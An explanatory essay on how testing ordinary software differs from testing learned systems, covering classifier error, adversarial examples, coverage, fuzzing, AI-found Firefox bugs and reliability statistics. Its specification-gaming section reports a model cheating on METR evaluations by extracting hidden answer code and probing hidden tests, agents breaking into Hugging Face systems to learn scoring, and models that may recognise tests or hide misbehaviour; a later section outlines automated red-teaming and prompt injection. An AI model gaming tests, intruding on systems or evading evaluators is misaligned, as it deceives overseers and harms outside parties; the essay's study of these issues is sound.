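False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and a grader misjudges 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The grader will catch 95 of the bad answers, but it will also flag 495 good ones, so about five out of six flagged answers will be good. If the developers improve the chatbot until only 10 answers are bad, the same grader will flag about 500 good answers to catch nine or ten bad ones. Someone testing a sorting function doesn't have this problem, because the check on the output is exact.

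### Whether a wrong answer from an accurate classifier is a bug

Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) write in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that a mismatch between expected and actual output indicates a fault in traditional software, but that a wrong answer from a classifier, which assigns each input to a category, "does not necessarily indicate a fault". For example, if a classifier labels 99 out of 100 photographs correctly, the one wrong label may not be the result of a fault.

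The argument for this view is that some error is inherent in the method. Consider a handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7. If 60% of the people who make such a mark mean 1, the best possible classifier will answer 1 and be wrong 40% of the time. Rules written by a programmer would do no better, because the image doesn't show which digit the writer meant. Insisting on a perfect score wouldn't help either, because engineers usually suspect that a model with 100% accuracy has fitted its training examples too closely and will do worse on new ones.

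In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) accept that statistical error is more plausibly part of machine learning than bugs were part of programming, but they object that developers can use this to avoid blame. They build on a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Nissenbaum argued that calling bugs inevitable let programmers escape blame for them, as a drawback of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

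Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is 94% accurate in testing. Nobody is held responsible for the harm its mistakes cause, because its developers can describe every mistake as expected if it does as well in hospitals, and can call the shortfall a bug if it does much worse. The real cause of the shortfall may be carelessness, or patients who differ from those in the training data.

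A single accuracy figure can also hide avoidable errors. Suppose a skin-cancer system misclassifies 100 of 10,000 photographs, making it 99% accurate. If 200 of the photographs show dark skin and 80 of the errors are in that group, the system misclassifies 40% of those photographs and about 0.2% of the rest. The training data probably contained too few photographs of dark skin, and the developers could have collected more.

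Each wrong diagnosis is a failure for the patient who receives it, whatever the system's average performance. Whether there is also a fault behind it depends on whether the developers could reasonably have avoided the error, not on the average. What counts as avoidable can change. Cooper and colleagues note that better debugging tools have turned some once "inevitable" bugs into signs of negligence.

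### The claim that software cannot malfunction

Avoidability is also central to the philosophical argument in *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) that, strictly speaking, ordinary software can't malfunction. A well-designed screwdriver may leave the factory with a bent tip, but one copy of a program can't be worse than the others in this way unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply x and y but types `x + y`, every copy will correctly add the numbers, so the error is in the design and the designer is responsible for it.

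In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as a Windows start-up file, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the update contained the same mistake, so no copy was defective compared with the others.

Floridi and colleagues also allow a looser sense, in which a type of software "misfunctions" if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable product could avoid. In their example, a car that squeals horribly is misfunctioning because other cars don't squeal. Exhaust fumes don't count as long as every comparable car produces them, but the authors expect people to change their minds as clean cars become available at a similar price. By the same reasoning, a 1% error rate might be acceptable in a classifier until a competitor achieves 0.1% at about the same cost.

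de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the strict argument assumes that engineers have complete control over what a machine does, through a self-contained piece of software. They think that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Many other people and organisations also take part in creating and running it, so a product's performance can vary even without a design error or a hardware failure.

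Their reply applies even more strongly to learned systems, because it's a stretch to call an invented court case a design error when nobody designed the weights. But a company can be responsible for a product it doesn't completely control, for example if it releases a chatbot to lawyers without checking how often it invents cases.

### How car-safety standards draw the line

The car industry deals with both kinds of problem without settling what counts as a malfunction. ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a coding mistake that sends the wrong value to the brakes.

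ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that remain when everything works as built but the function isn't good enough for the situation. For example, low sun might dazzle a camera so that the automatic braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian and the car hits them, even though no part has broken and the code follows the design. A vision system's statistical errors fall under this standard. It also covers misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

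The line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 doesn't separate AI from other software. A braking system with hand-written rules may mistake the radar echo from a metal bridge for a stationary car and brake needlessly. ISO 21448 covers that case too, and ISO 26262 can cover a coding mistake in the software that runs a neural network. Manufacturers who follow both standards have to look for both kinds of danger and reduce the risk. They can't dismiss a missed pedestrian on the grounds that the classifier performed at its advertised accuracy.

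### Specification gaming

A system can also score well on the tester's measure without doing what the tester wanted, which AI researchers call *specification gaming*. It resembles an ordinary requirements error, such as when the cinema's manager writes "over 65" but means "65 and over" and the programmer follows the instructions. Even a proof that the code meets its specification wouldn't expose this mistake.

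The difference lies in how a system comes to pass a check without doing what the tester intended. In the earlier example, the tester checks only that a sorting function's output is in ascending order. A human programmer will keep all the numbers anyway, because they know what sorting is for. An automatic search for the simplest function that passes the check might well produce one that returns an empty list. Training can have a similar effect, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the developers intended it.

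Programmers can also deliberately write software that games a measure. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had equipped diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that code, but a learned system can acquire comparable behaviour without anyone intending it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

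METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, its submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

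The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

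Some of the cheating may also come from ordinary weaknesses in the requirements. METR believes that the exact wording of the tasks and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might reduce cheating, but the tester would still have to check how the model got its result as well as whether the result passed.

Gaming a test can also do harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

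A fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it might become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out which explanation was right.

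## How test cases are chosen and what they miss

Testers can run only a tiny share of a program's possible inputs, so they choose some to stand for the rest. Whatever method they use, they assume that the system will treat two inputs alike if the inputs look alike to the testers. One test can stand for millions of inputs when this assumption is true, but when it is false, a system can pass every test and still fail on an input the testers thought they had covered.

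### Partitions and boundaries

In partition testing, the tester sorts inputs into groups called equivalence classes and tries one or two from each. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, explain that this assumes the system handles either every value in a class correctly or none of them. They think the assumption is often reasonable, provided the tester picks suitable classes.

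The cinema's rule suggests two age classes, under 65 and 65 or over, but the faulty ticket function puts 65-year-olds in the younger class. Testing one age from the middle of each class misses the fault, because the function is wrong only at 65.

The usual remedy is boundary testing, in which the tester also tries values on and beside each dividing line, here 64, 65 and 66. Testers choose these values because they know that programmers confuse `>` with `>=`, or start counting at 1 when they should start at 0. Much of the skill of testing written programs is knowing which mistakes programmers are likely to make.

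### Covering the code

Testers who can read the code can choose tests by how they exercise it. Tests achieve statement coverage when together they run every line, and branch coverage when they make every decision come out both true and false. A stricter criterion, *modified condition/decision coverage*, addresses decisions that combine several conditions.

Suppose the cinema now gives the lower price to anyone who is 65 or over or a student, but only on weekdays:

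```
if (age >= 65 or student) and weekday:
    price = 8
```

Two tests, one for each price, are enough for branch coverage. Under the stricter criterion, the tester must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For each one, there must be two tests in which that condition differs, the other conditions stay the same, and the decision comes out differently. Four tests can do this:

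| Test | 65 or over | Student | Weekday | Right price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | 8 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 12 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 12 |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of age, tests 2 and 3 the effect of being a student, and tests 1 and 4 the effect of the day. Trying every combination would take eight tests. Showing the effect of each of n conditions takes as few as n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n, so ten conditions need about 11 tests instead of 1,024. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, requires tests that show each condition's effect in this way for code whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

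Now suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so a 70-year-old gets the discount on Saturdays too. Tests 1 and 2 give branch coverage but miss the fault, while test 4 exposes it. But a tester could have shown the effect of the day by replacing test 4 with a test of a young student on a Saturday. That set also meets the criterion, and the faulty code passes it.

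A more basic weakness is that coverage measures only code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten about students altogether, the tests could cover every line without revealing the omission. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Among suites of the same size, those with higher coverage were only slightly to moderately better at catching faults that the researchers had planted.

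### Testing combinations of settings

Some faults appear only when several settings have particular values at the same time. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, but not when only one of these conditions was met.

A device with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10^20 combinations. But if two settings are enough to trigger every fault, the tests only need to include every pair of values for any two settings, and each test covers many pairs. Three on/off switches have eight combinations, but four tests (000, 011, 101 and 110) contain all four on/off pairs for any two of the switches. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of any three out of ten such switches, compared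 with the 1,024 tests needed to cover every combination of all ten.

The device with 20 settings has 4,845 possible sets of four settings, and each set has 10,000 combinations of values, for a total of 48,450,000. A single test covers 4,845 of these combinations, one from each set, so 10,000 tests would be enough if none overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests are needed in practice, which a computer can generate and run.

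Whether four is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger real faults. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of conditions would have caught 97% of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* now reports the same maximum of six across thousands of failure reports.

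That is good evidence about the failures people report but weaker evidence about the faults that remain, because a fault that needs nine conditions will seldom cause a failure for anyone to report. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the necessary number of conditions in advance. They also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and that most real settings have far more than ten values. The tester then has to group the values into classes and again assume that all values in a class behave alike.

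### Fuzzing

Fuzzing leaves the choice of inputs to a program, called a fuzzer. The most common type works in a loop:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool, which starts with a few ordinary examples.
2. It changes the input at random, for instance by flipping some bits or splicing in part of another input.
3. It runs the program under test and records which branches of the code the new input reaches.
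4. If the program crashes, or a checking tool reports misuse of memory, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it throws the input away and returns to the first step.

A fuzzer can repeat this loop thousands of times a second, and it needs no specification, because no input should make a program crash.

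Keeping the inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose an image viewer rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. Random bytes will match all four about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the viewer checks one byte at a time, a file with the right first byte gets one branch further than the others. The fuzzer keeps that file, works on the second byte, and can find all four within a few thousand runs. If the viewer compares all four bytes in one step, matching only some of them reaches no new code, so a simple fuzzer has to guess all four at once.

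Fuzzers therefore explore some code much better than other code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a fault in the Firefox browser that fuzzers missed for years. A web page can tell a table cell to stretch across all remaining rows. If a page did this in a table with more than 65,535 rows, a 16-bit number overflowed. The fault required only two conditions, well within the ceiling of six, but a tester who tried only tables of 1, 10 and 1,000 rows would also have missed it. Someone who had read the code and noticed the 16-bit number would have known which size to try.

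### Images that look the same

Image classifiers violate the tester's assumption far more often. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, 2013) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network then labelled them wrongly. Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*. The team found the changes with the same kind of calculation used in training, but adjusted the pixels instead of the weights. Networks with a different design or different training examples often got the same altered images wrong.

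Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel xᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If s is above zero, the classifier answers "cat". An attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change then pushes s the same way, and the total shift is

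ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For an image of 784 pixels with weights of size 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.02 (about five shades out of 256) shifts s by roughly 1.6 if all the changes push s in the same direction. That could easily turn "not a cat" into "cat". If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 0.06. A tester could add random noise to thousands of images, see no change in the answers and conclude that small changes don't matter.

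This is only part of the explanation, because large networks are not simple sums. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks are responding to real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can destroy that relationship by making a small change to each image.

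Their main experiment tested whether such features carry real information. They altered photographs slightly so that a network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, although a picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person. They then relabelled every picture with the network's answer, so that the dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network on the result. The labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly labelled about 63% of unaltered photographs in ten categories, where guessing would have scored 10%. It could only have learned this from patterns in the alterations.

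Nakkiran (2019) replied in the journal *Distill* that some adversarial examples are "just bugs, too". He constructed altered images that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one. So the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described explain many adversarial examples, but not all.

A wrong label is a failure for the user in either case. Ilyas and colleagues deny only that the training procedure malfunctioned. It used whatever patterns predicted the labels, and nobody had restricted it to patterns that people can see. The categories a tester picks by eye, such as "photographs of dogs", may therefore not match the distinctions the network makes. Engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular image will alter its label, but the proof covers only that image and slightly changed versions of it.

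Written programs can also distinguish between inputs that look alike to people. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on most screens, but a program that compares passwords will reject one in place of the other. A tester can see in the code that it compares character codes, not shapes. Nobody can read a large network's weights and list the distinctions it makes.

### Coverage for neural networks

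Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network. The code that applies the weights does the same multiplications and additions for nearly every image, so one photograph can run every line.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. The team counted a neuron as covered if its output rose above a threshold t for at least one test input:

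neuron coverage = (number of neurons that exceeded t at least once) / (number of neurons)

Their tool searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made several networks for the same task disagree, so it could detect errors by comparing the networks' answers. It found thousands of wrong answers, including one from a driving network that steered towards a guard rail when the image was darkened.

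Those wrong answers were real, but the search for disagreement might have found most of them without any attempt to cover more neurons. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified standard methods for generating adversarial examples to also raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests exposed fewer failures, looked less natural, and skewed the network's wrong answers towards a few categories.

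A plausible reason that coverage carries over badly to neural networks is that a neuron has no separate job that one high output would check, since it helps produce answers to many different inputs. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that code coverage is a weak guide to the quality of tests, but it does show which lines no test has run, and the tests cannot have caught a mistake in those lines.

### Test sets, behavioural suites and red teams

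Developers of learned systems rely more on *held-out* examples, which require no equivalence classes. They set these examples aside at random from their data before training and test the finished system on them. Because the selection is random, the score is a fair estimate of average performance on similar data. The estimate stops being fair if the examples leak into the training data, which can easily happen with text from the web.

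Deciding which test cases count as similar is hard. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original procedure for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The researchers attributed most of the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to developers having tuned their systems to the old test.

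*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes *behavioural* tests for language software, designed because a good average can hide a consistent weakness. A tester lists abilities, such as understanding negation, and fills in templates to produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food". Some tests check simple cases, and others check that a harmless change, such as a different name, doesn't affect the answer. The team found serious weaknesses in commercial products that scored well on held-out data. This is partition testing again, because the tester assumes that a few hundred negated sentences can represent all the others.

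By 2025, developers were using language models to run such tests on a large scale. A researcher using Petri, which Anthropic released that October, describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and imitates any outside tools, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation. Anthropic also reported that year that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. This undermines the assumption in a new way, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use, even if the two look identical to the researcher.

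Red teams look for the worst behaviour they can provoke from a model, rather than its average behaviour. In 2025 and 2026 the large AI companies used both automated attackers and specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. An automated attack resembles fuzzing. A program changes a prompt, sends it to the model, has a grader score the reply, and keeps the prompts that came closest to getting a forbidden answer. Unlike a fuzzer, which can recognise a crash with certainty, the grader can misjudge a reply.

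Red teams' successes show that a defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks often does much worse against attackers who study it and adapt. The same is true of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. When a red team finds nothing, developers learn that the team failed with the methods and time it had, but a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

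### Whether Firefox will run out of bugs

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, meaning bugs that an attacker might exploit. Mozilla had found them with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. The article concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers could at last expect to find them all.

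Mozilla had begun in February with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, a scan of nearly 6,000 files of code produced 112 reports, of which 22 were security bugs. For the larger search, Mozilla ran many copies of the model at once. Each copy was given part of the code and told to find a bug in it and build a test that demonstrated the bug. Running these tests filtered out the plausible but mistaken reports that had made earlier experiments impractical.

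Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence. One of the bugs had been in the code for 15 years and depended on rare conditions in distant parts of the browser, and another was 20 years old. Including bugs found by other means, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports a similar rise for Google's Chrome browser, with 1,072 security fixes in two versions released in June, slightly more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

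Mozilla was optimistic because it knew of no type of vulnerability that people could find and the model could not, and because the model had found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also believed that Firefox's modular design, meant to let people reason about whether each part is correct, should limit how obscure a bug can be. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further, telling *Wired* that automated methods could now cover, "as far as we can tell", the full space of bugs that create vulnerabilities (quoted by Jacobs in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*).

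Both observations are about bugs that somebody has found, so they can't rule out bugs that neither people nor the model would notice. The argument from design is better, although the 15-year-old bug doesn't fit it well, because that bug involved several modules at once. In May, Mozilla itself wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

In October, Saxe (2026) argued in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that developers can't infer that no bugs remain just because their search has stopped finding them. He compared the search to fishing in a murky lake, an analogy he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake. An angler who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake, or may need a net instead of a rod.

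Firefox's history supports him. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, using fuzzers, its own experts and reports from outsiders. Anyone who estimated the number of remaining bugs from that steady rate would have been badly wrong, as Mozilla discovered when it changed its tools. Statisticians can estimate how many bugs a search has missed, but only by assuming something about how the search finds them.

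Saxe's other objection is that some bugs can't be recognised from the code alone. Suppose a hospital lets only doctors who are American citizens see certain records, but its software also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the program, even a perfect reader of code can't tell that this is a mistake. Sometimes a person still has to decide what the rule should be. Mozilla's search avoided most of this difficulty by concentrating on bugs with recognisable symptoms, such as a program using memory that it has already released. Mozilla and Saxe could therefore both be right, since they are describing different kinds of bugs.

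Later releases give some idea of how the search is going. In October, as Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains, the organisation stopped grouping the memory bugs it finds itself under shared entries and began to publish an advisory for each. The Firefox 150 advisory had only 41 entries, so its total can't be compared with those of later releases. The new totals are closer to a count of bugs:

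| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 |
| Firefox 160.0.1 | 17 November | 2 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 |

The figures come from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026), Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026). Firefox now has a major release every two weeks, so the table covers about six weeks of work, with an average of about 63 fixes a week. The rate was roughly 100 a week in April and five a week in 2025.

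The supply of bugs had therefore not run out by late November, though it may have been shrinking. The counts can't show whether it was, because a better model can find more bugs even as fewer remain. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such totals are not a reliable measure of security on their own, and report that Mozilla is still searching with the newest models. Programmers are also constantly adding new code, and presumably new bugs.

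### Whether a learned system's failures are finite

Mozilla's claim that bugs are finite is trivially true in one sense, because a program of fixed length can contain only so many mistakes. The claim matters because it also means that developers could fix the faults one by one until none were left. An enormous number of web pages could trigger the overflow in Firefox's tables, but they all depended on the same fault, so a single correction was enough. Mozilla can recognise when two reports describe the same bug, so it can keep a list of bugs and cross off each one once it is fixed.

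A language model that accepts prompts of limited length also has a finite number of failing inputs, but there are far too many to list one by one, so developers would have to group them by cause. If two prompts both get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, there is no agreed way to tell whether they exploit the same fault. Further training against the first prompt may stop the second as well, or may stop only prompts that closely resemble the first. Until researchers can identify separate causes inside a model, "finite" in Mozilla's sense has no clear meaning for its failures.

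The contrast is weaker for the bugs that worry Saxe. Nobody can list every way a hospital's software might break unwritten rules, just as nobody can list every way a chatbot might give bad advice. Saxe expects that securing software and making AI behave as intended will both need a good deal of imperfect, good-enough engineering alongside formal guarantees. He thinks many people at AI companies see the first problem as easy and the second as hard.

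Mozilla's claim also depends on people being able to understand the code. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI writes more software, people may no longer be able to understand the programs, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

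## What passed tests say about the rate of failure

A tester may be able to estimate how often a system will fail even if nobody can find all its faults. To do so, the tester has to choose inputs with the same probabilities as in real use, which are called the *operational profile*. For the cinema, the profile would include the share of customers who are 30, 65 or 80, and the share who have vouchers. The boundary tests at 64, 65 and 66 are good at finding faults, but they can't support an estimate of the failure rate, because the tester picked those ages for being likely to reveal faults rather than for how often they occur.

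### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on one input picked at random from the operational profile. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians ask which value of p would make the probability of a clean run 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

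p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a system passes all of n random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 3/n of inputs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a run of operations without a complication.

Suppose 1% of the cinema's customers are 65 and have no voucher. The faulty ticket function overcharges all of them, yet 300 random tests would all pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single test for a 65-year-old without a voucher would have caught the fault.

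The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a payroll program and a chatbot. If a chatbot passes a million random prompts, its failure rate could still be three in a million, which is 3,000 failures a day at a billion prompts a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the chatbot would have to pass three billion prompts. A large company could run that many, but it would also have to judge the answers, and a grader that wrongly failed one good answer in a thousand would raise three million false alarms.

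### Failure rates too low to measure

American aviation rules call for each critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. This limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

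By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this target. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running at once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 running at once.

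The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of hours. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, and testers can't slow it down. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing to the same target would take about 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day and a computer could test each in a tenth of a second. Systems that act only in emergencies can receive inputs almost this rarely. British nuclear guidelines at the time allowed engineers to assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety software, which about 30,000 passed tests could support. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

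Testers can also try to shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

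Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to restart the count of passed tests after every change. This is a particular problem for learned systems, because retraining can change all the weights at once.

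### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with almost no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

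t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore claim only an even chance of another thousand. To claim the same chance for a billion hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure.

A more confident observer can start with a stronger prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to give the system an even chance of surviving a million hours once it had passed. In one of their examples, the observer already had to put the chance at 46% before the test, so passing it added only four percentage points.

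The prior could come from a development method with a good record. If all ten of the method's earlier products met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the estimated chance that the next product will meet its targets is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves a one in twelve chance that it won't, even if it resembles the earlier products.

Statisticians also disagree about which prior best represents ignorance. After a million passed tests, one common prior gives an average failure rate of about one in a million, and another gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead and putting all the available information into the prior. That is good advice, but a factor of two hardly matters when the evidence falls short by a factor of a thousand or more.

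An engineer can support a prior about a written program by keeping a safety function short and separate, having others read the code, or proving something about it. With a large language model, the engineer has much less evidence apart from tests. But only some written programs have this advantage. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software engineers had made many strong claims for their methods with little evidence, and a sprawling payroll system that nobody fully understands may not justify a much stronger prior than a neural network does.

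### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than this. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

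Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so they probably passed 275 million within weeks.

That milestone alone doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation assumes no deaths at all, and a single one would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Less severe crashes are common enough to compare:

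| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Crashes involving Waymo | Expected with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | About 182 | About 1,023 |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |
| Death alone | No separate figure | About 3 deaths at the 2016 national rate |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the rates and differences that El Español and Clubic report. Luck does not plausibly explain either difference. With 182 injury crashes, the margin of error is about 15%. Three serious crashes are consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, still far below 58.

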